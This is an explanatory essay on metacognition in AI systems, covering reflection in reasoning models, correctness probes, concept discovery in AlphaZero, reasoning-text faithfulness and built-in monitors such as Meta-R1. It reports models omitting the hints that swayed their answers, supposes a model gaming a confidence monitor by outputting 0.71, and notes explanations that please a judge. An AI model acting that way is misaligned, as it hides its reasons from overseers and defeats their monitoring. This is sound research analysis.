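The examples with wrong answers are the most informative because Llama could not have learned correct solutions from them, so it must have benefited from the form of the reasoning. Llama picked up habits from these examples, such as abandoning a failed combination of numbers, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it when those habits led to success. The padded examples make it unlikely that extra length alone explains the improvement.

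The two sets of maths text are also comparable, because another language model had rewritten both into the same question-and-answer format and each contained 8.3 million tokens. The difference in Llama's later improvement therefore probably comes from the behaviours in the text. But Llama had already learned from ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model that had never seen anyone correct a mistake.

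After Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. This is evidence that reinforcement learning favours strategies, metacognitive or otherwise, according to how useful they are for the task. Gandhi and colleagues also claim that some initial behaviours are necessary for improvement, which seems too strong given how little Mistral-Small-24B reflected before it improved. A more cautious reading is that starting with the behaviours makes improvement much faster. Llama had only 250 training steps to discover them, and a larger model or a longer run might have done so.

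Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Instead it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without stating why it rejected each one. The model still controlled its search, but part of its strategy had become less explicit. The typist's colleague in the first section similarly kept checking his work after he stopped reciting the rule.

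### Does reflection improve the answer?

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's responses are more accurate when they include reflection, as we might expect if reflection helps. They chose questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

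That comparison is hard to interpret. A model that monitored itself well would reflect mainly when something had gone wrong, so its reflective responses would start from a worse position. If they still ended up as accurate as the others, reflection might have corrected the errors. The Sokoban circles raised the same difficulty, because the agent tended to circle when its plan was poor. Xie and colleagues found that responses with "verify" scored better than those without it, while responses with "recheck" scored worse. They suggest the model writes "recheck" when it is uncertain. If so, "recheck" could be a sign of monitoring even though it goes with lower scores.

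In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked how answers change within a response. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long reasoning text. They used another language model to find every place where a response reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection and compared each answer with the next.

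More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the models' tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The pattern held for models trained by reinforcement learning and for models that learned from another model's responses.

The figure of 2% understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers are already right and don't need correcting. In an experiment that better shows its value, Kang and colleagues built a detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached its first answer. The model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore reduced errors by about a fifth, from 19.1% of problems to 15.3%, but took 43% more tokens.

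The definition of reflection also excludes corrections made before the first answer. R1-Zero's "aha moment" would not count, because the model restarted partway through its working. Stopping a model after its first answer does not measure how often it caught mistakes before that answer.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning to find the source of the improvement. In the smaller model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1. In the larger model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3. These results show that reinforcement learning can make a reflective model more accurate without making it much better at correcting its answers. Both models had already learned to write long reasoning text from examples, so the results may not apply to R1-Zero,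 which had no such examples.

Reflection in the training text may still help indirectly. Kang and colleagues took long solutions by other models and cut them off at different points, from the first statement of the answer to the sixth. They trained two models on these texts, using the same total number of tokens each time. Models trained on the longest texts scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better correction for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer texts taught the models several ways to solve the same problem.

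MuZero may be a similar case, since its trained network played Atari games well with almost no search. In both cases, extra computation during training seems to have improved the network's immediate response. If this also happens when a language model learns from its own successful responses, checking its answers could help the model learn even if it rarely changes an answer after training.

Examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions in which a right answer followed a wrong one, from none to all. Whatever the share, when a trained model gave a wrong answer, its next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. The Countdown experiments, where examples of good habits helped Llama so much, had a different setup. Llama had few of those habits before it saw the examples, and it then practised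 them under reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues' models saw plenty of checking in every version of the training text and had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Thinking that costs nothing

The reward for R1-Zero didn't include a penalty for length. In the formula for the value of computation, the penalty for extra thinking was therefore close to zero as long as the response stayed below the token limit. A check that had only a small chance of finding a mistake was worth making, even on an easy problem. Extra thinking reduced the reward for Jensen's agents and the Sokoban agent, so they had more reason to be selective.

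This probably explains some of the redundant checking. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems than on complex ones, but still reasons too much about some simple questions. Kang and colleagues found that models wrote more before their first answer on hard problems, which looks like sensible control. After that answer, however, they reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what a person with limited thinking time would do.

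To save tokens without losing as much accuracy, Kang and colleagues added a small network that predicted, from the question alone, whether reflection was likely to correct an answer. If so, the model could continue to its third answer before stopping. With this network, the model used 24.5% fewer tokens than usual, and its accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead of 3.8. The network is a separate component that people trained for this purpose. It responds to a cue about difficulty that any observer could use, and it can't detect that a particular solution has gone wrong.

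### Can the activations predict a wrong answer?

A model might contain better information about its errors than its behaviour suggests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether the answer it had just reached was correct. They divided the reasoning text at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and gave the probes the last layer's activations at the end of each part that contained an answer. They tested six models on maths and logic problems. Five had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, by reinforcement learning.

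The researchers measured the probes by the chance that a correct answer would get a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On problems like those in their training data, all of the probes scored at least about 0.7, except on some logic problems, where they scored slightly lower. The best exceeded 0.9. Many worked with only a weighted sum of the activations, so information about whether an answer was correct was easy to extract. The probes' probabilities were also usually within about 0.1 of the actual share of correct answers.

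The activations held some information about whether the current attempt would succeed before the model had written its answer. In one model, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through the attempt and about 74% accurate just before the end, compared with 79% at its best.

The probes didn't always transfer. In the same model, a probe trained on school maths problems scored 0.80 on harder maths problems, almost as well as a probe trained on the harder ones, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, which is close to guessing. Either the model represents correctness differently in the two areas, or the probe had learned cues that are specific to maths.

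Those cues might be public. Any reader can see that long, confused working is a sign of trouble, and hard questions are more likely to lead to wrong answers whoever attempts them. Researchers could compare each probe with one that receives only the text and one that uses a different model's activations on the same text. If the original probe did better than both, that would be good evidence of a private signal.

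Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model once its answer seemed likely enough to be right. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. They infer that the models encode whether their answers are correct but don't use this information efficiently. The saving shows that the models could have stopped earlier, but not that they ignored the signal, because they may have used it sometimes, or used it to choose the next step instead of deciding when to stop. Researchers could help test this by pushing the activations towards "probably wrong", which should make a model that uses the signal check its work more often.

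The origin of the signal is also uncertain. A probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model that writes short solutions, than on a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on long reasoning improves self-verification. But the related model learned by imitation, with no reward for correct answers, and long solutions also give a probe more material. QwQ-32B did learn from reward, but Zhang and colleagues had no version from before that training to compare it with. To find out whether reinforcement learning creates or strengthens the signal, researchers could apply the same method to DeepSeek-V3 Base and R1-Zero, giving both models the same solutions to read.

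### Self-play and rewards for useful thinking

Researchers have also adapted self-play to language models. In SPIRAL, a method from 2025, a model plays simple text-based games against copies of itself and earns rewards for winning. It receives no reward for reflecting, so any increase in reflection would be emergent in the same limited sense as R1-Zero's. Self-play removes the need for questions with known answers, but the model still starts with what it learned from human text.

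Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, has one model invent programming problems and solve them, while a program runs the code to check the results. The model earns a reward for each correct answer. For inventing a problem, it earns more the less often it solves the problem, but nothing if it never does. For example, a problem that it solves on a quarter of its attempts earns 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns 0. To do well, the model has to find problems near the limit of its ability. Much like the choice of starting positions by regret in AlphaZero, this is useful self-assessment that the designers built into the training. The model still has to learn how to judge which problems are near its limit.

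Meta-reinforcement fine-tuning, also from 2025, rewards progress within a response. It treats a long solution as a series of attempts, much as Duan and colleagues let their agents make several attempts at the same maze. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the model gets a bonus when a stretch of reasoning raises its chance of finishing correctly. If a stretch raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.7, it adds 0.3 to the bonus, while a further check that leaves the chance at 0.7 adds nothing. This discourages the redundant confirmations that Kang and colleagues found. But the bonus is close to a direct reward for the value of computation, so if the model learns to reflect only where it helps, it will have learned a behavior the bonus was designed to teach.

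## What it costs to read a learned strategy, and what built-in monitoring offers instead

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that makes a chess program search longer whenever the values of its two best moves are within 0.1 of each other. Anyone with the source code can find the rule and change 0.1 to 0.2. Predicting where the rule will fail is harder, because two values can be far apart and both wrong.

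If a network had learned the same habit in training, researchers could not read it in the code. They would have to discover that the strategy exists, usually by experimenting on the agent's behaviour, and then locate it in the weights or activations. Predicting where it fails and changing it without damaging something else would be further tasks.

Being able to do one of these jobs doesn't mean being able to do the others. Researchers showed that the Sokoban agent probably paces to gain thinking time, but they have not located what makes it pace. Amateurs can predict which Go positions KataGo will misjudge without knowing anything about its network. Researchers were able to weaken Leela's preference for safe moves, but Leela then failed some puzzles it had solved before.

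### Why reward doesn't identify the strategy

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that these difficulties are a reason not to rely on reward alone to produce metacognition. They distinguish object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, from metacognitive strategies, which manage the object-level ones. In one of their examples, a cardiologist must choose between trusting her own judgement and trusting a junior colleague who knows the patient better. Both rules are sensible, and she needs metacognitive skill to tell which one fits the case.

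They expect machines to learn rules of thumb well enough from experience and from others, but doubt that machines will learn to choose between strategies this way. Training usually scores a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them. This "may indirectly select for sound decision-making strategies", but developers can't easily tell which strategies training has selected because the models are so hard to interpret.

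Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 training questions, get 76 of them right, and decline the same 20. One declines when its candidate answers disagree, and the other declines when a question contains rare words, because hard training questions happened to contain them. Their rewards are identical, so further training on those questions will not separate them. But on hard questions in plain language, the first model will still decline, while the second will answer confidently.

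The argument holds for reward, but developers have other evidence. They could easily write 100 hard questions in plain language and see which model declines them. The same approach helped in the debate about monkeys, where experimenters changed the cues and watched whether the behaviour followed. But somebody would have to think of testing for rare words to discover that the second model relies on them.

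Johnson and colleagues suggest two ways to train metacognition more directly. Developers could first train a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as admitting ignorance, and then train it to carry the strategy out. Or they could check whether the model can plausibly explain its strategies, and then train strategies and outputs together. In either case, developers could judge the model by what a wise person would do or by whether people accept its explanations. But rewarding acceptable explanations brings back the original problem, because a model can please a judge with a good explanation of a choice it made for some other reason.

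### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's search is easy to read because people wrote it, but researchers have to infer how its network evaluates positions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had learned to represent concepts that human players use. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

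They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones score king safety or piece mobility. Many came from Stockfish 8's formula for evaluating positions, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's activations at each of its 20 main layers, at many points during a million training steps. For every combination of concept, layer and training step, they trained a linear probe to predict the concept. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised the probes for using many of them. For concepts with a range of values, they scored each probe by

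*r*² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that has learned nothing scores 0. As controls, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board and trained other probes to predict random numbers.

Probes predicted many concepts better from the activations than from the board. Accuracy often began to rise around step 32,000, when the network's opening play was also changing quickly. By step 64,000, *r*² for Stockfish's total score exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. A second training run followed almost the same course. When the researchers used the concepts to predict the network's value output, the number and type of pieces mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

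The probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Later work on Leela found more detailed evidence of look-ahead.

This method can find only concepts that researchers can already define, because they need a formula for a concept before they can train a probe for it. An idea that no player has ever described will not turn up. The method is also limited for studying metacognition, because McGrath and colleagues define every concept as a function of the position alone, so its value is the same whichever network evaluates the board. The likelihood that a particular network will misjudge a position also depends on the network, so it falls outside this definition. To look for it, researchers would have to label each position by how well that network judged it.

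The scores are also hard to interpret. The probes did badly on several pawn concepts, but this may be because a board has many pawns and the probes could use only a few activations. Accuracy for threats peaked in the early layers and then fell, so a researcher who examined only the last layer would have missed most of the information. Even a high score doesn't prove that the network represents a concept, because it may represent something else that tends to accompany the concept.

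Interventions could help, but McGrath and colleagues point out that chess concepts are entangled. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so an experimenter can't change one fact without changing the other. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem but may produce a state that never occurs in play.

The probes' mistakes pointed to a difference between Stockfish and AlphaZero that nobody had set out to look for. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account.

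### Concepts without a human name

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero by starting from the program's preferences rather than from human labels.

They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search produced a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If the program prefers a line because of some concept, the activations along that line should contain more of it (or less, if the concept is something to avoid). The researchers therefore looked for a direction *v* in the space of activations such that

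*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step,

where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along an inferior one. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few activations. When they tested the method on themes that chess players already knew, pushing the activations along the direction for a theme helped AlphaZero to solve puzzles on it.

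Most of the directions found this way are useless, because they fit a single position or can't be taught. To filter them, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, one that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions. They trained the student on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on others. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

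A second filter eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first, removing those that were no easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A concept passes the second filter, and so counts as "new", if AlphaZero's games represent it better than human games do, but it may still occur in human play. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

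### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. The players first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

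| Grandmaster | Puzzles per test | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but two of them solved only one or two more puzzles than before, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Also, no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, which was the comparison that made the experiment with student networks convincing. The players may therefore have learned the sort of move AlphaZero tends to play in general, without learning the particular concepts. But the scores may also understate what they learned, because some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

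One of the puzzles shows what a concept can look like. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for the concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations, and two afterwards.

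The extraction method produced a direction in the activations and a set of positions, but no description of this concept. From these, the researchers concluded that the concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. Locating something in a network and understanding it can therefore require separate work.

All these concepts concern chess. The method might recover a metacognitive strategy if researchers compared positions that the program judged correctly with equally complicated ones that it misjudged, instead of comparing good lines with bad ones. They would then look for a direction that separates the two groups. The regret-guided version of AlphaZero already collects the misjudged positions.

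### Does reasoning text make this cheaper?

Researchers may be able to skip much of this work when a language model writes out its reasoning, provided the text is legible and faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually led to the answer. Anyone can then see, without training a probe, that the model went back to check a calculation.

Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's text was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. The reward depended on the answer and the format, so it did not encourage the model to keep to one language. When they trained the more polished DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. The text became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. This shows that the reasoning that earns the most reward need not be the easiest for people to follow.

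Faithful explanations are harder to get. Johnson and colleagues describe two views of how people explain their own thinking. On one view, people observe the strategy they are using and report it, so a system with metacognition can explain itself with no extra work. On the other, people can't observe their strategy, so they infer a plausible reason from what they did, much as they would for someone else. If a language model produces its reasoning text in this second way, the text may be useful but wrong about how the model reached its answer.

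They cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, as evidence that models can give false explanations. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Further reinforcement learning on answers alone raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

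So rewarding correct answers gave the model only a small incentive to be open about its reasons. The test is severe because a model can follow a hint without needing to write down any reasoning. In a long calculation, the model uses the earlier steps to produce the later ones, so it can't easily leave them all out. The figures also describe models from early 2025, and newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

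Reasoning text therefore makes it much easier to find a candidate strategy, but it doesn't verify that the model uses it. Verification still needs an intervention, though an easier one than editing activations. A researcher can delete a check from the text, or insert an error just before it, and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same regardless of the check's result, the check probably didn't affect it. A model can also use a strategy that doesn't appear in its text. In the Countdown experiments, Qwen kept rejecting bad combinations of numbers after it had stopped writing down why.

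### Building the monitor in

Designers could avoid some of these costs by writing the monitor themselves. Johnson and colleagues list several possible components. One is a checkpoint that estimates how uncertain a model is and makes it pause when its confidence falls below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.7 and the estimate 0.6, the model would have to try again or look for outside confirmation, and anyone could see from a log why it had stopped. Other proposals include

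- labels that record how reliable each source of information has been, with a source losing influence when its claims lead to errors;
- a controller that chooses which of several specialised modules should handle a task;
- a separate auditor that examines the main system's reasoning for contradictions;
- training on explanations, so that a model narrates its metacognitive steps to the user;
- several independent systems that have to agree, or debate each other, before they give an answer.

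They argue that such systems should be easier to explain, but they do not measure this. Building them also requires some idea of what good monitoring consists of, because a designer who guesses wrong will build a monitor that is easy to read but tracks the wrong thing. Conway-Smith argues that engineers need a clear account of how metacognition works and how it can be learned, and he thinks our understanding of it in humans is still incomplete.

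### Meta-R1 and its supervisor

In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a working system of this type, using a separate language model for each of Nelson and Narens's two levels. The object level is a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. The meta level is a much smaller ordinary model, with 1.5 billion parameters in the basic version and 3 billion in the Pro version.

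The small model first restates the problem, rates it as easy, medium or hard, and chooses a style of reasoning. The rating sets a limit on the number of steps. While the large model works, a program counts two groups of words in each stretch of its text. Words such as "let" and "assume" belong to derivations, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" tend to mark a change of approach. When either group becomes unusually frequent, the small model checks that stretch for the corresponding kind of error. It also makes a full check if too much text passes without one.

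If the small model finds a mistake, it writes advice. The program then forces the large model to produce that advice, word for word, as the next part of its reasoning. When the steps run out, the program inserts a sentence stating that the thinking is finished, and the large model has to answer.

The researchers tested the system on three sets of maths problems. These are the averages.

| Large model | Supervisor | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
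|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | none | 84.0% | 5,691 |
| 14 billion | 1.5 billion | 85.7% | 3,831 |
| 14 billion | 3 billion | 87.0% | 3,941 |
| 32 billion | none | 87.4% | 4,588 |
| 32 billion | 1.5 billion | 88.2% | 3,302 |
| 32 billion | 3 billion | 89.5% | 3,478 |

The supervisor raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3 percentage points and saved between a quarter and a third of the tokens. Dong and colleagues report a gain of up to 27.3%, which seems to refer to a single comparison on the 2024 AIME competition problems. The Pro version scored 70.0%, and a model trained with a length penalty, the weakest rival in the table, scored 55.0%. The 15-point difference is 27.3% of the lower score. The same large model without a supervisor scored 64.4%, and because the test has only 30 problems, the Pro version's improvement over that score amounts to fewer than two problems.

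They also removed one stage at a time from the basic version, using the 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the error checks during reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on one set of problems and 0.7 on another. Removing either the planning stage or the forced stop lowered it by at most 0.3 points, but the model used more tokens.

Meta-R1 is in some respects easier to inspect than R1-Zero. An observer can see when the supervisor stepped in, which words triggered it and what it advised. But the word counts are a crude signal. A burst of "wait" may mean that the model is stuck or that it has just caught its own mistake, and a calculation with a wrong step may contain no such words. The main experiments report accuracy and token counts, but not the share of flagged passages that contained an error. The large model is also still a trained network with its own learned patterns of reflection,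 and it is as hard as before to discover why it accepts one piece of advice and ignores another.

### When a confidence component is worth reading

A component labelled "confidence" helps an observer only if its output is accurate and controls what the system does. Two of the game programs show how either condition can fail.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is clearly labelled, and its search relies on that estimate, but the estimate stayed above 99% in games that the program was about to lose. Leela's value output, by contrast, was usually accurate enough to show that the network was discarding the right move, but the network can't use that output in a single pass.

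Researchers can test a built-in monitor in the same way as a learned one, by comparing its confidence with the results in unfamiliar situations and by setting the confidence by hand to see whether behaviour changes. Building the monitor in saves designers the work of locating it and most of the work of adjusting its threshold. It saves much less of the work of predicting where the monitor fails, because the confidence value usually comes from a trained network.

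Further training could also change what the number means. Suppose a model has to pause whenever its confidence is below 0.7, and each pause reduces its reward. If training adjusts the confidence output along with the rest of the model, the model may learn to output 0.71 on questions it is likely to get wrong. The output would still be labeled "confidence", and an observer who relied on that label would be worse off than one who had no label.

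Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that metacognition should be a general design principle for AI, and they are frank about these difficulties. Their proposal is to choose a system and a controller together so as to minimise

the loss on the task + α × the cost of the computation + β × the overhead of the controller,

where α and β set how much the costs count. Consider a controller that can send each of 100 questions to a small model, at a cost of 1 unit, or a large one, at a cost of 10. Both models answer the 80 easy questions correctly. On the 20 hard ones, the large model is always right and the small one is right half the time, and each error costs 30 units. Using the small model throughout costs 100 + 300 = 400 units, and using the large one costs 1,000. A controller that sends just the hard questions to the large model brings the total down to 280, so it is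 worth having if its own overhead is less than 120.

If the controller recognises only half of the hard questions, the total rises to 340 and the overhead has to stay below 60. A monitor's accuracy therefore determines whether it is worth building as well as reading.

Chuprov and colleagues note that even an accurate monitor can make a system worse at classification if the system detects its errors but can't replace them with better answers. Suppose a program labels 100 pictures "cat" and is right about 80 of them. A monitor flags 18 of the 20 errors and, by mistake, 8 of the correct labels, so it judges 90 of the 100 labels correctly. The program changes every flagged label to "dog", but only 6 of the 18 flagged errors are pictures of dogs. This poor control step gains 6 correct labels and loses 8, leaving 78 correct instead of 80.

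### Metacognition without a separate module

In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) propose that metacognition should use the same machinery as ordinary cognition, without a separate component. They work on cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a mind in which long-term memories, perception and action exchange information through a working memory. Some of these architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, add special modules to monitor and adjust ordinary cognition. On Laird and colleagues' account, an agent is engaged in metacognition whenever it reasons about information concerning its own processing.

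This requires three additions to the standard design. Each module reports its state to working memory, such as that a memory search has failed or that an answer feels familiar. A record of past episodes lets the agent review its earlier reasoning. The agent can also represent imagined situations without confusing them with the present one.

In one of their examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle recalls the word "tripe", and its memory module reports that the word is uncommon. The agent tries to remember where it has seen the word and can't recall a particular occasion, but the word feels very familiar. It concludes that a word both rare and familiar was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle, so it tries something else. The agent bases this decision on two facts about its own memory, using the same reasoning process that it uses to choose letters.

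The proposal shows that the absence of a module is weak evidence against metacognition, though it includes no experiments to show that the unified design works better. Dong and colleagues instead argue that single networks trained by reinforcement learning lack the structure that sophisticated metacognition requires, and they point to specialised regions in the human brain. Jensen's agents are evidence against a general version of this claim, because a network of 100 units with no separate controller learned when to stop and think.

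The unified design still differs greatly from a learned strategy. In Laird and colleagues' scheme, "retrieval failed" appears as a symbol in a part of working memory that the designers chose, and the agent can reason about its own processing only when such a symbol is there. The monitoring has no separate component, but it is explicit in that designers wrote the channels and an observer can read their contents. This suggests that a system's legibility depends more on whether the information passes through a format people can read than on whether monitoring has its own module.

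A learned strategy can use such a format too. In the real-time games described earlier, the program learns how long to plan, but its decision is always a number of frames from one to four. An observer can read each decision without knowing why the network made it.

### Learned and built-in monitoring on equal terms

Built-in monitors may be easier to read, but they may also be more rigid. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make the argument about rigidity in *Position*, which concerns self-improving agents. They call metacognition extrinsic when a fixed procedure designed by people decides what an agent should learn and how, and intrinsic when the agent makes those decisions as it learns. The distinction depends on who has control during learning, since people design every agent at the start.

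They see two ways a fixed procedure can fail. First, it may not suit a new domain. For example, retraining a model on its own successful solutions works for maths problems with known answers but not for tasks where nobody can check the result. Second, the agent may outgrow the procedure. As a model gets better at producing solutions, its ability to evaluate them may not keep up, and a loop that relies on its evaluations then stops helping.

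Liu and van der Schaar's best example of the alternative is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It tracks the skills it has acquired and uses that record to choose its next task. Voyager outperformed versions with externally guided learning, including one that followed a curriculum designed by an expert. But its method of acquiring each skill was fixed, and the comparison tested how it chose tasks, not how it detected errors. Liu and van der Schaar say that rigorous, systematic studies are still needed to compare the two approaches, and they warn that agents that direct their own learning will need closer oversight.

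The results for Meta-R1 come closest to comparing learned and built-in control in reasoning models. They include S-GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to stop reasoning early. With the same 14-billion-parameter model, S-GRPO averaged 84.7% accuracy with 3,194 tokens, while Meta-R1 Pro, whose monitoring is built in, averaged 87.0% with 3,941. The comparison is uneven because Meta-R1 used a second model and S-GRPO did not. Meta-R1's monitor also supervised a model that had already learned to reflect by imitation.

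Nobody seems to have compared learned and built-in monitoring on equal terms, and neither of these results shows which is easier to understand. A fair test would train two copies of one network with the same data and computing power. One copy would get a confidence output and a written rule for using it, while the other could develop its own way of deciding when to think longer. Researchers who had not built either system would then try to predict its errors on new kinds of problem, and to make it more cautious without lowering its accuracy elsewhere. Their hours and success rates on each task would measure how much effort each system takes to understand and adjust, which people on both sides of the debate have so far mostly assumed.
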